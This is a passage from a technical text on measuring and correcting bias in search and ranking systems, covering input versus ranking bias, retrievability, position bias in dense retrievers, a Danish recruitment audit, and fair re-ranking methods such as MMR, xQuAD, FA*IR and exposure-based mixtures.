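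Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the method to Twitter before the 2016 US presidential primaries. Their 25 queries were the names of 17 candidates and eight phrases for the parties' debates. For about a week in December 2015, they ran each query every ten minutes and saved the top 20 results, which gave them 28,800 snapshots. For the input, they used Twitter's public data feed to collect more than 8.2 million tweets containing the same terms. They scored each tweet by its author's likely party, which they inferred from the interests of the accounts the author followed. A value of +1 is Democratic and −1 is Republican.

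| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates, average of 3 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Republican candidates, average of 14 | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Republican debate, average of 4 phrases | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The results for Sanders and Bush both leaned towards the candidate's own party, but for different reasons. Most of the lean in the Sanders results came from the people tweeting about him. The tweets about Bush leaned slightly Democratic, but the ranking produced a list that leaned Republican. The researchers also found that 1,000 random Twitter users had an average lean of 0.25 and 1,000 random tweets had an average of 0.30, so the collection leaned Democratic before anyone searched. Each query then picked out a part of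 it with a different lean.

A ranking bias isn't necessarily unfair. Kulshrestha and colleagues found no consistent tilt towards either party. On average, the ranking moved the results for each party's candidates towards that party's side, and someone who searches for a candidate may well want to read what the campaign and its supporters have written. Trump's results moved towards the Democratic side instead, which probably hurt him, since the tweets by Democratic authors that the researchers sampled from his results all criticised or mocked him.

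The researchers also tried to explain the ranking bias by reordering the tweets by number of retweets or likes. For most queries, the bias was similar to that of Twitter's own ranking. For Bush, it was −0.46 by retweets and −0.34 by likes, compared with Twitter's −0.40. They conclude that popularity explains much of the bias. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because all three rankings contain only tweets that had already reached Twitter's top results.

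The input figures have problems too. About a quarter of the tweets in the search results were missing from the data feed, so the measured pool was incomplete. An author's party is also a poor guide to neutral tweets. Of the sampled tweets that people judged neutral, 55 percent came from authors whom the method had classed as Democratic. A pool with many neutral tweets would therefore look more Democratic than it was.

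Outsiders cannot see the pool for most commercial search engines, so Kulshrestha and colleagues could measure only the output on Google. They suggest approximating the input with an unweighted average over a much longer list of results, but the engine's ranking has already shaped that list.

### What the subtraction cannot show

In the recruiting example, 20 of the 26 missing points arise before the ranking, but the subtraction does not explain why the pool was only 30 percent women. Perhaps few women have uploaded CVs, because the profession has long hired mostly men. Perhaps the database is evenly split, but recruiters filter for unbroken management experience. Or the retriever may miss CVs that describe the same work in less common words. Each of these causes would produce the same pool but need a different remedy.

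The other six points may or may not be an error. If the men in the pool suited the job better, an accurate ranker would also give them more exposure. Determining whether they did requires evidence other than the scores, as with the red and blue gig workers.

The 20 and 6 points also do not predict what a repair would achieve. In the example, each woman in the pool gets on average 74 percent as much exposure as each man. If the company made the pool half women and this ratio stayed the same, women would get 42 percent of the exposure. The ranking would then lower their share by almost 8 points instead of 6.

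An average can also hide biases in opposite directions. Ranking bias averages 0.04 across the four phrases for the Republican debate, but it is 0.26 for "republican debate" and −0.09 for "rep debate". Finally, earlier rankings may have shaped the pool. If women stop updating their CVs because nobody contacts them, the effect of last year's ranking is counted as input bias this year.

### The collection, the index and the query

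To explain a skewed pool, an auditor can start by examining the collection. A hiring site can compare the people whose CVs it holds with the people who work in a profession or hold the relevant qualification. The site has to choose which reference population to use, so the choice of target matters here as well.

For web search, the auditor also needs to know which sites are missing from the index. Vaughan and Thelwall's 2004 study, which Kulshrestha and colleagues cite, found that search engines covered US sites better than those of some other countries. Fang and colleagues note that site owners can publish instructions that guide crawlers, so a group of sites may be missing because their owners kept crawlers out.

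The searcher's query then narrows the collection. Fang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Kopeinik and colleagues showed people a search result and asked them to write a query for it. Queries for a page about what enables some men to become CEOs included "how to be a ceo", while queries for the version about women included "how to be a female ceo". The experiment found significant gender bias in how people word queries. If people specify gender mainly when they are looking for women, a system that learns from clicks on the plain query will associate "ceo" with men.

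Small changes in wording also affect results when the searcher has no such intention. On Twitter, the input bias and output bias were 0.27 and 0.53 for "republican debate", 0.40 and 0.31 for "rep debate", and 0.10 and 0.04 for "#gopdebate". The hashtag's results differed partly because different people used it. "Rep debate" had the most Democratic input of the three, but its output bias was in the middle because of the ranking.

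Search engines also suggest wording for queries. For *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, a 2021 study, Haak and Schaer (2026) collected suggestions for the names of German politicians from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day for 34 months. They sorted the suggested words into personal topics, places, and politics and economics. For each topic, they scored each politician by how often suggestions appeared and how high they ranked. The average score for politics and economics was 0.70 for men and 0.49 for women, and the difference remained after they controlled for age, party and region. An earlier analysis that ignored rank and frequency had found only minor signs of bias.

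The result may depend on the method. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2022 study by the same two researchers found more political and economic suggestions for women than for men. Even a stable difference would not reveal its source, because suggestions reflect what other people have searched for. The engine may favour personal topics for women, or the public may ask about them more often. An auditor would need the search logs to distinguish these explanations, and the companies keep those logs private.

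### Items the retriever rarely reaches

If the collection and the query are balanced but the pool isn't, the retriever is the likely source. Retrievability, the measure that Azzopardi and Vinay proposed in 2008, is how easily an item can be reached by any query. An auditor runs a large set of queries Q and counts how often document d appears in the top k:

r(d) = (number of queries in Q that return d in the top k) / |Q|

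The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequal these values are. It is 0 if all documents are equally easy to reach and close to 1 if a few documents fill nearly all the places. The auditor can also compare groups. Fang and colleagues report that Otterbacher and colleagues compared photos of men and women in image searches for "person" in 2017. Photos of men were much more retrievable, even for a searcher willing to look through many images.

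Retrievability depends on the retrieval model as well as the documents. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) reports that it varies between models even when the queries stay the same, so an auditor can swap the model and see how much the inequality changes.

The measure ignores relevance, which makes a high Gini coefficient hard to interpret. A page about income tax answers more people's questions than a page about a rare moss, so a good search engine will return it more often. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) address this by comparing documents only within a topic. They grouped about 101,000 real Bing queries by meaning into 5,000 topics, ran the queries on 8.8 million passages, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each topic. They gave a passage 1/log(1 + rank) each time it appeared in the top 100, instead of counting its appearances in the top k.

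| Retrieval model | Gini, whole collection | Gini, average topic | Gini, worst topic | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.741 | 0.213 |
| SPLADE | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.580 | 0.446 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.399 | 0.297 | 0.542 | 0.421 |
| BM25, then TCT-ColBERT | 0.447 | 0.283 | 0.720 | 0.371 |
| BM25, then MonoT5 | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.712 | 0.396 |

SPLADE, which learns how much weight to give each word, spreads exposure most evenly over the whole collection but least evenly within the average topic. An auditor who used only the first column could therefore pick the wrong model.

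The topic averages are close together, though, and they have a floor. The lowest value for any topic was 0.184 for all five models, which is exactly the Gini coefficient this formula gives for a single list of 100 results. A topic with one query will always have this value, whatever the model. With about 20 queries per topic, some of the fall from the first column to the second is a mathematical effect of having so few queries. The floor also implies that the calculation leaves out passages that appeared in no list, which have the worst exposure of all.

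A more direct test is whether the retriever finds an item when it should. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a large random sample of subjects with Wikipedia pages. The queries were related subjects, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. Each subject's page was mixed with 799 unrelated ones, and the retriever succeeded if it placed the right page in the top 50. Contriever, a widely used retriever, succeeded about 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for picking pages at random. Few people would type such queries, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary searches. But the failures were systematic enough that a simple model could predict fairly well which subjects a retriever would miss from how it represented them.

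### Following retrieval bias back to the training data

Dense retrievers such as Contriever turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) traces part of the bias in these models to their training labels. Annotators judge only a few documents per query, and those they mark as relevant tend to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. Niche, fragmentary or very technical documents often go unjudged. A retriever trained on these labels can learn to treat some kinds of document as relevant whatever the query.

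To show that this could happen, Valentini and colleagues added a meaningless marker to 90 percent of the relevant documents in a small training set and to 10 percent of the others. In a test where the marker carried no information, the trained retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the marker, while BM25, which doesn't learn from labels, did not.

They then looked for the same effect in three leading retrievers. They used a simple classifier to score how closely each Wikipedia paragraph resembled the documents that labellers had marked as relevant. They paired paragraphs from the top tenth with otherwise similar ones from the bottom tenth, for example of similar length, and had a language model write queries for each. The retrievers found the high-scoring paragraphs substantially more easily, but the gap was much smaller for BM25.

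Rankings can also be biased by where in a document the answer appears. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested the stages separately. When the answer moved from the first 100 characters of a passage to beyond the 500th, the nDCG of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 85 to 71 out of 100. BM25 rose slightly, from 77 to 79, and a reranker stayed at about 94. The bias therefore lies in the dense retriever.

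In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) then asked what causes this bias. They trained eight models of different designs on four sets of about 41,000 examples each, which differed only in where the answer appeared in the document. Models came to favour the position where they had seen answers in training, whether the beginning, middle or end. Training on an even mix reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 percent. Because Yu and colleagues changed only the data, their results are stronger evidence of a source than any comparison of finished systems. Some models kept part of their original tendency, so the data is not the only cause.

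Retrievers also favour familiar answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared passages that differed only in the answer they mentioned. All eight retrievers they tested tended to rank a passage higher if it mentioned an answer the model already rated as likely, even when the passage made a false statement about that answer.

These experiments show that style, layout and familiarity affect who gets into the pool, but none of them compares groups of providers. These effects become a disparity between groups if, for example, small local organisations write shorter and more technical pages than large ones. An auditor would have to check that separately.

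### Scores and clicks

An auditor can test whether a ranker reacts to a group label by changing only that label. Researchers have long sent employers identical CVs under different names, and the same approach works on a ranking model. This method misses indirect signals, such as a career break, that the model may use in place of gender.

Comparing outcomes at equal scores can reveal these. In the earlier example, the red workers had a true relevance of 0.90 and a recorded score of 0.72. Employers would be happy with them 90 percent of the time, but would be happy with blue workers accurately scored at 0.72 only 72 percent of the time. If one group does better than another at the same score, its scores are too low. A causal model that corrects scores also needs this kind of evidence. However, outcomes exist only for people whom the system showed to someone, and if prejudiced employers give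 red workers worse ratings, the scores will look accurate.

Clicks depend on an item's position, its quality and the searchers' preferences. If a platform shuffles the results for a small share of searches, position no longer favours either group in those searches, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from the searchers or the items. The platform can also train one copy of its model on the shuffled searches and another on ordinary ones. If the copy trained on ordinary searches scores a group lower, the feedback loop is adding to the gap. Some searchers get worse results while the shuffling lasts.

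### A trace through a recruitment service

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed candidates through several stages at Jobindex, the Danish agency where they had earlier interviewed staff and job seekers. Their data, from April 2023 to July 2025, covers 58,765 jobs and about 1.35 million contacts with candidates. For each job, a recommender first showed the recruiter 100 candidates. The recruiter could use this list and then search the CV database by keyword, or skip the list and only search. The search results did not show candidates' names, photos or gender.

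For each stage, Kaya and Bogers calculated a conditional parity ratio, which is the chance that a woman's CV got that far divided by the chance for a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances. The table gives averages over the period. The row for top recommendations includes only as many candidates as the recruiter contacted for that job, to show what would have happened if the agency had automatically contacted the top-ranked candidates.

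| Stage | Recruiters alone | Recommender alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all 100 | – | 0.642 | 0.659 |
| Recommended, top only | – | 0.699 | 0.710 |
| Viewed | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 |

For recruiters working alone, most of the gap was there before they chose anyone. Women own about 48 percent of the CVs in the database whose owner's gender Jobindex knows or can infer. If the same was true of the CVs online each month, a ratio of 0.687 means that women were about 39 percent of the candidates recruiters saw. Recruiters clicked on the women and men they saw at nearly the same rate, and were then about 18 percent more likely to contact a woman than a man, which raised women's share to about 43 percent of the candidates contacted. Women's share therefore fell between the database and the results page, where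 the recruiters' keywords and filters, the search engine and the mix of jobs all play a part, and the data does not separate their effects.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that the ratio rises because recruiters give more thought to each later step. Alternatively, the searches may have let through fewer but better-qualified women, who then deserved more contacts.

The recommender's gap also arose early, when it chose its list of 100. Ordering the list reduced the gap, since the top recommendations had a higher ratio than the full list. Kaya and Bogers think the model may have learned from data from before September 2021, when recruiters still saw names and photos, but they did not test this.

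Kaya and Bogers' main conclusion is that recruiters and the recommender together produce fairer lists than either alone. The ratio for contacted candidates was 0.854 with both and 0.813 for recruiters alone. It was 0.876 for candidates whom recruiters found through their own searches after looking at the recommendations. The researchers infer that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches.

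The comparison is too weak to support this because recruiters chose when to use the recommender, partly by the industry and difficulty of the job. The table also suggests that the jobs differed. The recommender produced a list for every job, and its ratio was 0.659 for the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.642 overall, which implies about 0.61 for the jobs where they skipped it. The same model made both sets of lists, so this difference of almost 0.05 must come from the jobs and the candidates available for them. It is as large as the 0.041 difference in contacts that the study attributes to combining people and AI. Randomly assigning which jobs use the recommender would settle whether the combination causes that difference.

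Another limit is that the ratios in the table compare a list with everyone whose CV was online, while the people interviewed at Jobindex wanted to compare it with the qualified candidates. If more of the jobs were in construction than in nursing, women would have a lower ratio even under perfectly fair selection. The mix of jobs probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Kaya and Bogers found that men were more likely to be contacted than women in 85 percent of the 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.59 among electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where 64 percent of the CVs belong to women.

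The gender labels are a smaller concern. Kaya and Bogers inferred almost half of them from first names and could not determine gender for 23 percent of all CVs, but the trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired, so it is unclear whether women's better chances of being contacted led to jobs.

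## Re-ranking with diversity and exposure constraints

Most fair-ranking methods re-rank the candidate pool. Researchers first developed this technique to help searchers by keeping the first page of results from repeating the same answer. Several fairness methods use the same algorithms, with groups of people in place of topics.

### Diversification for searchers

Carbonell and Goldstein introduced maximal marginal relevance (MMR) in 1998. It builds a list one place at a time. For each place, it computes the following for every item d not yet in the list, and takes the item with the highest value:

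MMR(d) = λ × rel(d) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here rel(d) is the relevance score, and the last term is d's similarity to the most similar item s already in the list. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and at 1 the method sorts by relevance alone. Suppose a tutorial on the Python language is in first place. A near-copy of it has relevance 0.59 and similarity 0.95, and a page about the snake has relevance 0.40 and similarity 0.10. With λ = 0.7, the copy scores 0.413 − 0.285 = 0.128 and the snake page scores 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25, so the snake page comes second.

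MMR needs only relevance scores and a measure of similarity. It doesn't model the query's possible meanings, so it cannot guarantee that the list covers any particular one. For example, it could still fill the page with ten tutorials that differ greatly in style but all address the same meaning.

Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2015), in *Search Result Diversification*, survey methods for ambiguous queries. In 2010 they had proposed one themselves, xQuAD, which starts from an explicit list of meanings. A search engine can derive these from the ways people reword a query. Each item's value is then:

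(1 − λ) × P(d | q) + λ × Σ P(m | q) × P(d | m) × Π (1 − P(s | m))

The sum runs over the meanings m. P(m | q) is the share of searchers who have that meaning in mind, and P(d | m) is the chance that item d satisfies them. The product runs over the items already in the list and gives the chance that none of them has satisfied those searchers. Each good item for a meaning therefore lowers the value of the next item for that meaning.

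Sixty percent of people who search for "python" want the programming language and 40 percent want the snake. Suppose any good page satisfies half of the people it is meant for, and λ is 1, which isolates the second term. A programming page is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and a snake page 0.20, so a programming page comes first. A second programming page is worth only 0.15, so a snake page takes second place. The two meanings continue to alternate, so the top ten has five pages for each.

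Five of the ten places is more than the snake's 40 percent. Dang and Croft's PM-2, from 2012, is instead designed to allocate places to meanings proportionally, as a parliament allocates seats to parties. It gives six of the ten places to programming and four to the snake. Choosing between five and four places for the snake is similar to choosing a fairness target.

Re-ranking has to finish before the results page loads. In *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results*, Capannini, Perego and colleagues (2011) found that their method, OptSelect, was about a hundred times faster than xQuAD and another leading method and diversified results about as well. They also used people's query refinements to estimate which queries were ambiguous, so that the engine could diversify results only for those queries.

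### Social groups in place of topics

A designer can use MMR for fairness by defining workers in the same group as similar. In the four-worker example, A takes first place. B then has a penalty for being blue like A, while C has none, so C comes second for any λ below 0.99. B and D now have the same penalty, since each shares a group with someone in the list, and B comes third because its score is higher. The result is A, C, B, D, the mixed order that still gave the blue group twice the exposure of the red. MMR compares an item only with its closest match in the list, so once each group has one member there, it ranks the remaining workers by score.

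xQuAD adapts better. Groups replace meanings, P(m | q) becomes the weight the designer gives each group, and the value of another member keeps falling as the group fills up the list.

The Fair Ranking track of the Text Retrieval Conference tested such methods on academic search. As Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*, entrants had to reorder paper abstracts for queries from Semantic Scholar to represent relevant authors from several groups fairly. Entrants did not learn what the groups were until they had submitted their systems, which ruled out quotas and favoured methods that work under many definitions of a group.

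One team guessed at the hidden groups by making up its own from characteristics of the papers, such as their topics, and diversified the results over these with MMR, xQuAD and PM-2. Its xQuAD system was the fairest in the 2019 track under both official groupings. In further experiments on the 2019 and 2020 data, xQuAD made exposure for the hidden groups up to 50 percent fairer over repeated searches, and topic-based groups worked particularly well.

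The 50 percent figure is the best case. Spreading exposure over topics helps a hidden group only if its authors tend to write about different topics from everyone else. If women and men in a field study the same topics, a list that covers all the topics can still consist of papers by men.

### Representation constraints

A designer who knows the groups can require a number of places for each. FA\*IR, the algorithm that Zehlike and colleagues built around their prefix test, needs a score and a group label for every candidate, the length k of the list, the minimum share p and the corrected threshold for the test. It then works as follows:

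1. Sort the protected candidates and the other candidates into two queues by score.
2. Use the binomial test to compute the minimum number of protected candidates for each prefix of the list.
3. At each place, if the list would otherwise fall below the minimum, take the best remaining protected candidate.
4. Otherwise, take the best remaining candidate from either queue.

If the pool has at least k candidates from each group, every prefix of the result passes the test. Candidates from the same group also stay in order of score. Zehlike and colleagues prove that among lists with these two properties, FA\*IR's minimizes the largest harm to any one candidate. They measure harm by how far a candidate's score exceeds that of someone ranked above them or, if the candidate is left out, that of someone on the list.

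FA\*IR does not change the ranking of the four gig workers. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the test requires at least one red worker in the first four places, and C, who is red, is already third in the sorted list. The blue group therefore keeps four times the exposure of the red group. The test cannot distinguish unfair treatment from chance on such a short list.

Zehlike and colleagues also ran FA\*IR on much longer lists, using data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and from the SAT, the university admissions test in the earlier example.

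| List | Protected group | Minimum p | Share when sorted | Share with FA\*IR | nDCG | Places lost by the worst-treated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with the lowest COMPAS risk | African Americans | 50% | 25% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| 100 German borrowers with the best credit | under 35 | 60% | 24% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| 100 German borrowers with the best credit | under 25 | 20% | 9% | 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
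| 1,500 students with the highest SAT scores | women | 60% | 49% | 57% | 1.000 | 365 |

The shares are below p because the test allows any shortfall that chance could explain. The loss from re-ranking looks tiny in nDCG but large in the last column. In the SAT list, one student fell 365 places and now ranks below a woman whose score was lower by less than 2 percent of the score range. Sorting by score had turned equally small differences into gaps of hundreds of places. Both columns are calculated from the scores as given, so neither shows whether the people who moved down had deserved their original places.

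LinkedIn chose a simpler rule for its recruiter search. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes Det-Greedy, an algorithm that handles any number of groups. Each group has a desired share p of the list. In the first k places, it should have at least p × k members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. At each place, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring candidate from the groups about to miss their minimum or, if there are none, from the groups still below their maximum.

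If each group's share is 50 percent, A takes first place. The red group must have one member by place 2, so C comes next. Either group may take place 3, so it goes to B, who has the higher score, and D comes last. This is the same order that MMR produces, because both methods count people and don't account for the steep fall in attention between first and second place.

Geyik and colleagues prove that Det-Greedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups but can fail with four or more. Suppose four groups should have 35, 35, 15 and 15 percent of the places, and the two best candidates, one from each small group, take places 1 and 2. Each large group must have at least one member in the top three, since 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, but only one of those places is left.

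Two variants favour the group whose minimum will come due soonest. They never failed in a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten, though Geyik and colleagues could not prove that they never will. A fourth algorithm is proven never to fail. It waits until a group's minimum rises, adds that group's next candidate at the end of the ranking, and then moves the candidate up past weaker ones as long as none of them drops below the last position that meets their own group's minimum. Det-Greedy had the highest nDCG of the four. LinkedIn used it because it was simple and gender had no more than three values in its data.

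LinkedIn sets the desired shares to match the gender split among everyone who meets the recruiter's search criteria. Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons for applying the rule last: it works with any scoring model, and other rules may change the list after scoring, for instance by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company. They also found re-ranking easier than removing bias from the training data, because other features can reveal gender and both models and features keep changing. They regard re-ranking as a "fail-safe" that complements work on the data and the model.

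### When items belong to several groups

An image of a scientist shows the person's gender, apparent ethnicity and approximate age, so a ranking of such images may have to meet constraints on several properties at once. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) study the general problem in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*. They start with the value of putting each item in each position, the properties of each item, and lower and upper limits on the number of items with each property in every prefix of the list. They then look for the most valuable list that meets all the limits.

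The difficulty depends on Δ, the largest number of properties that any item has. If Δ is 1, the groups don't overlap, and an exact solution takes a reasonable amount of time. With only upper limits, a greedy method finds the best list in time roughly proportional to the size of the input. If Δ is 3 or more, even determining whether any list satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

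Celis and colleagues therefore offer an approximation for upper limits, which requires a plentiful supply of suitable items. It guarantees a list worth at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best one, but the list may exceed each limit by up to a factor of two. For the images, with three properties, the list might be worth only a fifth of the best one and show eight men where the limit was four. Celis and colleagues expect much better results in practice, because the worst cases involve valuable items that have many restricted properties.

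LinkedIn's framework avoids overlap by treating each combination of attribute values as a separate group. Three genders and three age groups give nine groups, and each candidate belongs to exactly one. However, Det-Greedy then loses its guarantee, and some combinations may have very few candidates.

A related problem is combining several rankings, such as those of a hiring panel, into one fair list. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) presents a fast method that finds the best fair top k. For a complete ranking of all candidates, the paper guarantees a result at most twice as far from the panel's rankings as the best fair one, improving on the previous guarantee of three times.

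### Equal exposure from a mixture of lists

In the four-worker example, first place receives 0.5 of the 0.9375 units of attention, or 53 percent. The group in first place gets more than half the exposure, so no single order can give the groups equal exposure. Singh and Joachims address this by showing different orders in different searches.

They don't search through the possible orders, of which ten items already have more than three million. Their unknowns are the probabilities P(i, j) that item i appears at position j. With u(i) for relevance and v(j) for attention, the method maximises the searcher's expected benefit:

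Σ u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

Each item's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each position's. The fairness rule is one more equation:

Σ f(i) × P(i, j) × v(j) = 0

For equal exposure, f(i) is 1/(number of blue workers) for each blue worker and −1/(number of red workers) for each red worker. Also dividing f(i) by the group's average relevance makes exposure proportional to relevance. The objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. It has N² unknowns for N items, or 10,000 for 100 candidates.

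The solution is a table giving the probability of each item appearing at each position, but the system must show each user a single list. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that any such table is a weighted mixture of ordinary lists. To find these lists, the system picks an order in which every item has a positive probability of being at its position. It gives that order a weight equal to the smallest of these probabilities, subtracts the weight from each of them, and repeats until the table is all zeros. This takes at most (N − 1)² + 1 lists for N items. For each search, the system draws one list at random according to the weights.

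One mixture for the gig workers shows A, B, C, D half the time and C, D, A, B the other half. Each group then gets an exposure of (0.75 + 0.1875) / 2 = 0.46875, and the employer's expected benefit falls about 0.7 percent, from 0.856 to 0.850. Making exposure proportional to the recorded scores changes little, since the first order would then appear 51 percent of the time.

The linear programme would find a slightly cheaper mixture with the same group totals.

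| Orders shown | Blue | Red | A | B | C | D | Loss to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD always | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | – |
| ACBD always | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.1% |
| ABCD and CDAB, half each | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.7% |
| ACBD and CADB, half each | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.5% |
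| Each worker in each place a quarter of the time | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.8% |

The mixture with the smallest loss saves 0.2 percentage points by always putting A and C in the top two places. B and D then get a quarter of the exposure of A and C, even though all four are in fact equally good. The constraint covers only the group totals, so the programme meets it while giving the lower-scoring members less exposure. Singh and Joachims notice the same effect in their own example and suggest adding constraints for more attributes or, at the extreme, treating each person as a group. Doing that here would lose the employer 0.8 percent.

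The guarantee holds only on average. An employer who searches once sees one list, with one group on top. If no other employer ever posts that job, the other group never ranks on top for it. Singh and Joachims suggest choosing the list using a code derived from the searcher's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

### Correcting over a series of searches

Random mixing has no memory. By chance, a worker could be at the bottom of several lists in a row. Biega and colleagues instead use the running totals from their unfairness measure, A(i) for item i's attention and R(i) for its relevance. Before each search, the system assigns items to positions so as to minimise the sum of:

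|A(i) + w(j) − (R(i) + r(i))|

Here w(j) is the attention at the new position j, and r(i) is the relevance of item i to the new query. The new list must keep at least a fraction θ of the sorted list's ranking quality. The problem is an integer linear programme because each item is either at a position or not, and it requires no group labels.

Suppose the first employer sees A, B, C, D. A then has 53 percent of the attention and D has 7 percent, although each has 25 percent of the relevance. For the next employer, the reverse order, D, C, B, A, gives the smallest total gap between attention and relevance. B and C then have the largest deficits, so they take the top two places in the third list.

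Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guest ratings as relevance and repeating the same search 20,000 times. Under the fixed order, unfairness grew steadily. With no minimum quality, it stayed low, and when only the first result got attention, it fell almost to zero each time every listing had been ranked first. Geneva has 1,728 listings, so a host there might wait more than 1,700 searches for a turn. Even with θ at 1, unfairness could be reduced somewhat, because many listings had the same rating and could swap places without lowering ranking quality.

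The quality floor guarantees searchers a minimum ranking quality, but hosts get no equivalent guarantee. When relevance fell steeply from one item to the next and only first place counted, setting the floor θ to 0.5 or more left the order unchanged.

The integer programme could not handle thousands of listings, so the system passed it only 100, a mix of the most relevant and those with the largest deficits. This caused another problem, because the quality constraint sometimes ruled out every listing with a large deficit. The system then went back to sorting by relevance, and unfairness rose again until some of the more relevant listings had built up deficits too.

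In later work, the system still corrects each list without knowing which queries will follow. *What's in a Query* (2025) treats a view as a chance event whose probability depends on position, and compares the distributions of attention and relevance that build up across different queries.

### Fairness as part of training

A developer can also train the ranking model itself to spread exposure, which removes the need for a separate step after scoring. Training adjusts the model in whatever direction reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad its output is. Sorting makes this difficult when the loss depends on the order of the items. A small change in a score usually leaves the order, and therefore the loss, unchanged until two items suddenly swap, so the developer can't use the loss to find which direction is better.

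*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that ranks at random, with better odds for higher scores. It draws the first item with a probability proportional to e^score, then draws each later item the same way from those that remain. With scores of 0.92 to 0.89, each of the gig workers comes first about a quarter of the time. With scores of 92 to 89, A comes first 64 percent of the time. The model can therefore learn how much to favour the top candidates as well as whom to favour.

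Each item now has an expected exposure θ, which changes smoothly with the scores. With ρ for an item's relevance label, one fairness loss averages the following over all pairs of items:

(θ(i) / ρ(i) − θ(j) / ρ(j))²

The measure is zero when exposure is proportional to relevance. An item with zero relevance would make the fraction infinite, so another version uses (θ(i)ρ(j) − θ(j)ρ(i))².

Computing exposure exactly would require going through every possible order of the items, so Oosterhuis and colleagues estimate it from a sample of rankings. At each position in a sampled ranking, they count every remaining item's chance of being placed next, not just that of the item chosen, which gets more information out of each sample. A developer then only has to write the loss as a function of exposure, in about three lines of code, and standard software handles the remaining computation.

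In tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues, an earlier method for the same task, PL-Rank, became numerically unstable and started to get worse within 250 passes through the data. On a benchmark of 30,000 web queries, the new method reached an nDCG of about 0.48 when trained for relevance alone, compared with at most 0.46 for PL-Rank. They report that for fairness losses, the new method is much easier to implement and no less effective.

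A fairness loss gives a weaker guarantee than a constraint. It pushes the model towards fair exposure on average over the training queries, but exposure on a new query can be quite different. Combining it with a relevance loss also requires deciding how much weight to give each.

### When diversity and fairness part

Diversification and exposure constraints can give similar lists, as they do when the groups are defined by topic. Wang and Joachims (2020), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, prove that in general neither goal implies the other, and that pursuing one can harm the other.

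Suppose two publishers each have pages about the Python language and about the snake. An exposure constraint divides attention between the publishers, but the ranking still favors the pages from each that most people want. The top places may all go to programming pages from both publishers, leaving nothing for people who want the snake. Diversification would include a snake page, but without regard to which publisher it came from. If searchers look only at the first result, diversification always puts a page for the most common meaning there, so a publisher without such a page gets no exposure.

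Fairness and diversity conflict over duplicates. If two shops sell the same kettle at the same price, a fairness rule gives both a share of the attention, while maximal marginal relevance (MMR) pushes the second shop down because its page adds nothing new.

Diversity measures and exposure constraints differ formally in when they take the average. A diversity measure in this framework first calculates how well one list serves each meaning, then applies a function with diminishing returns, such as a logarithm, and only then averages over meanings and lists. Each list therefore has to cover several meanings to score well. An exposure constraint averages over the lists first and checks only the result.

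In the four-worker example, showing A, D, C, B and C, B, A, D half the time each puts every worker at every position exactly as often as the mixture of A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B does, so exposure and expected benefit are the same. But suppose blue workers do plumbing and red workers do gardening, half the employers want each, and every employer stops after two results. An employer then finds a suitable worker half the time with A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B, but always finds one with A, D, C, B and C, B, A, D.

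Wang and Joachims use this freedom in their algorithm. It first solves for the position probabilities that best serve different groups of searchers under an exposure constraint, then splits these into lists that are as diverse as it can find. Fairness takes priority by design, so the lists can be only as diverse as the probabilities allow.

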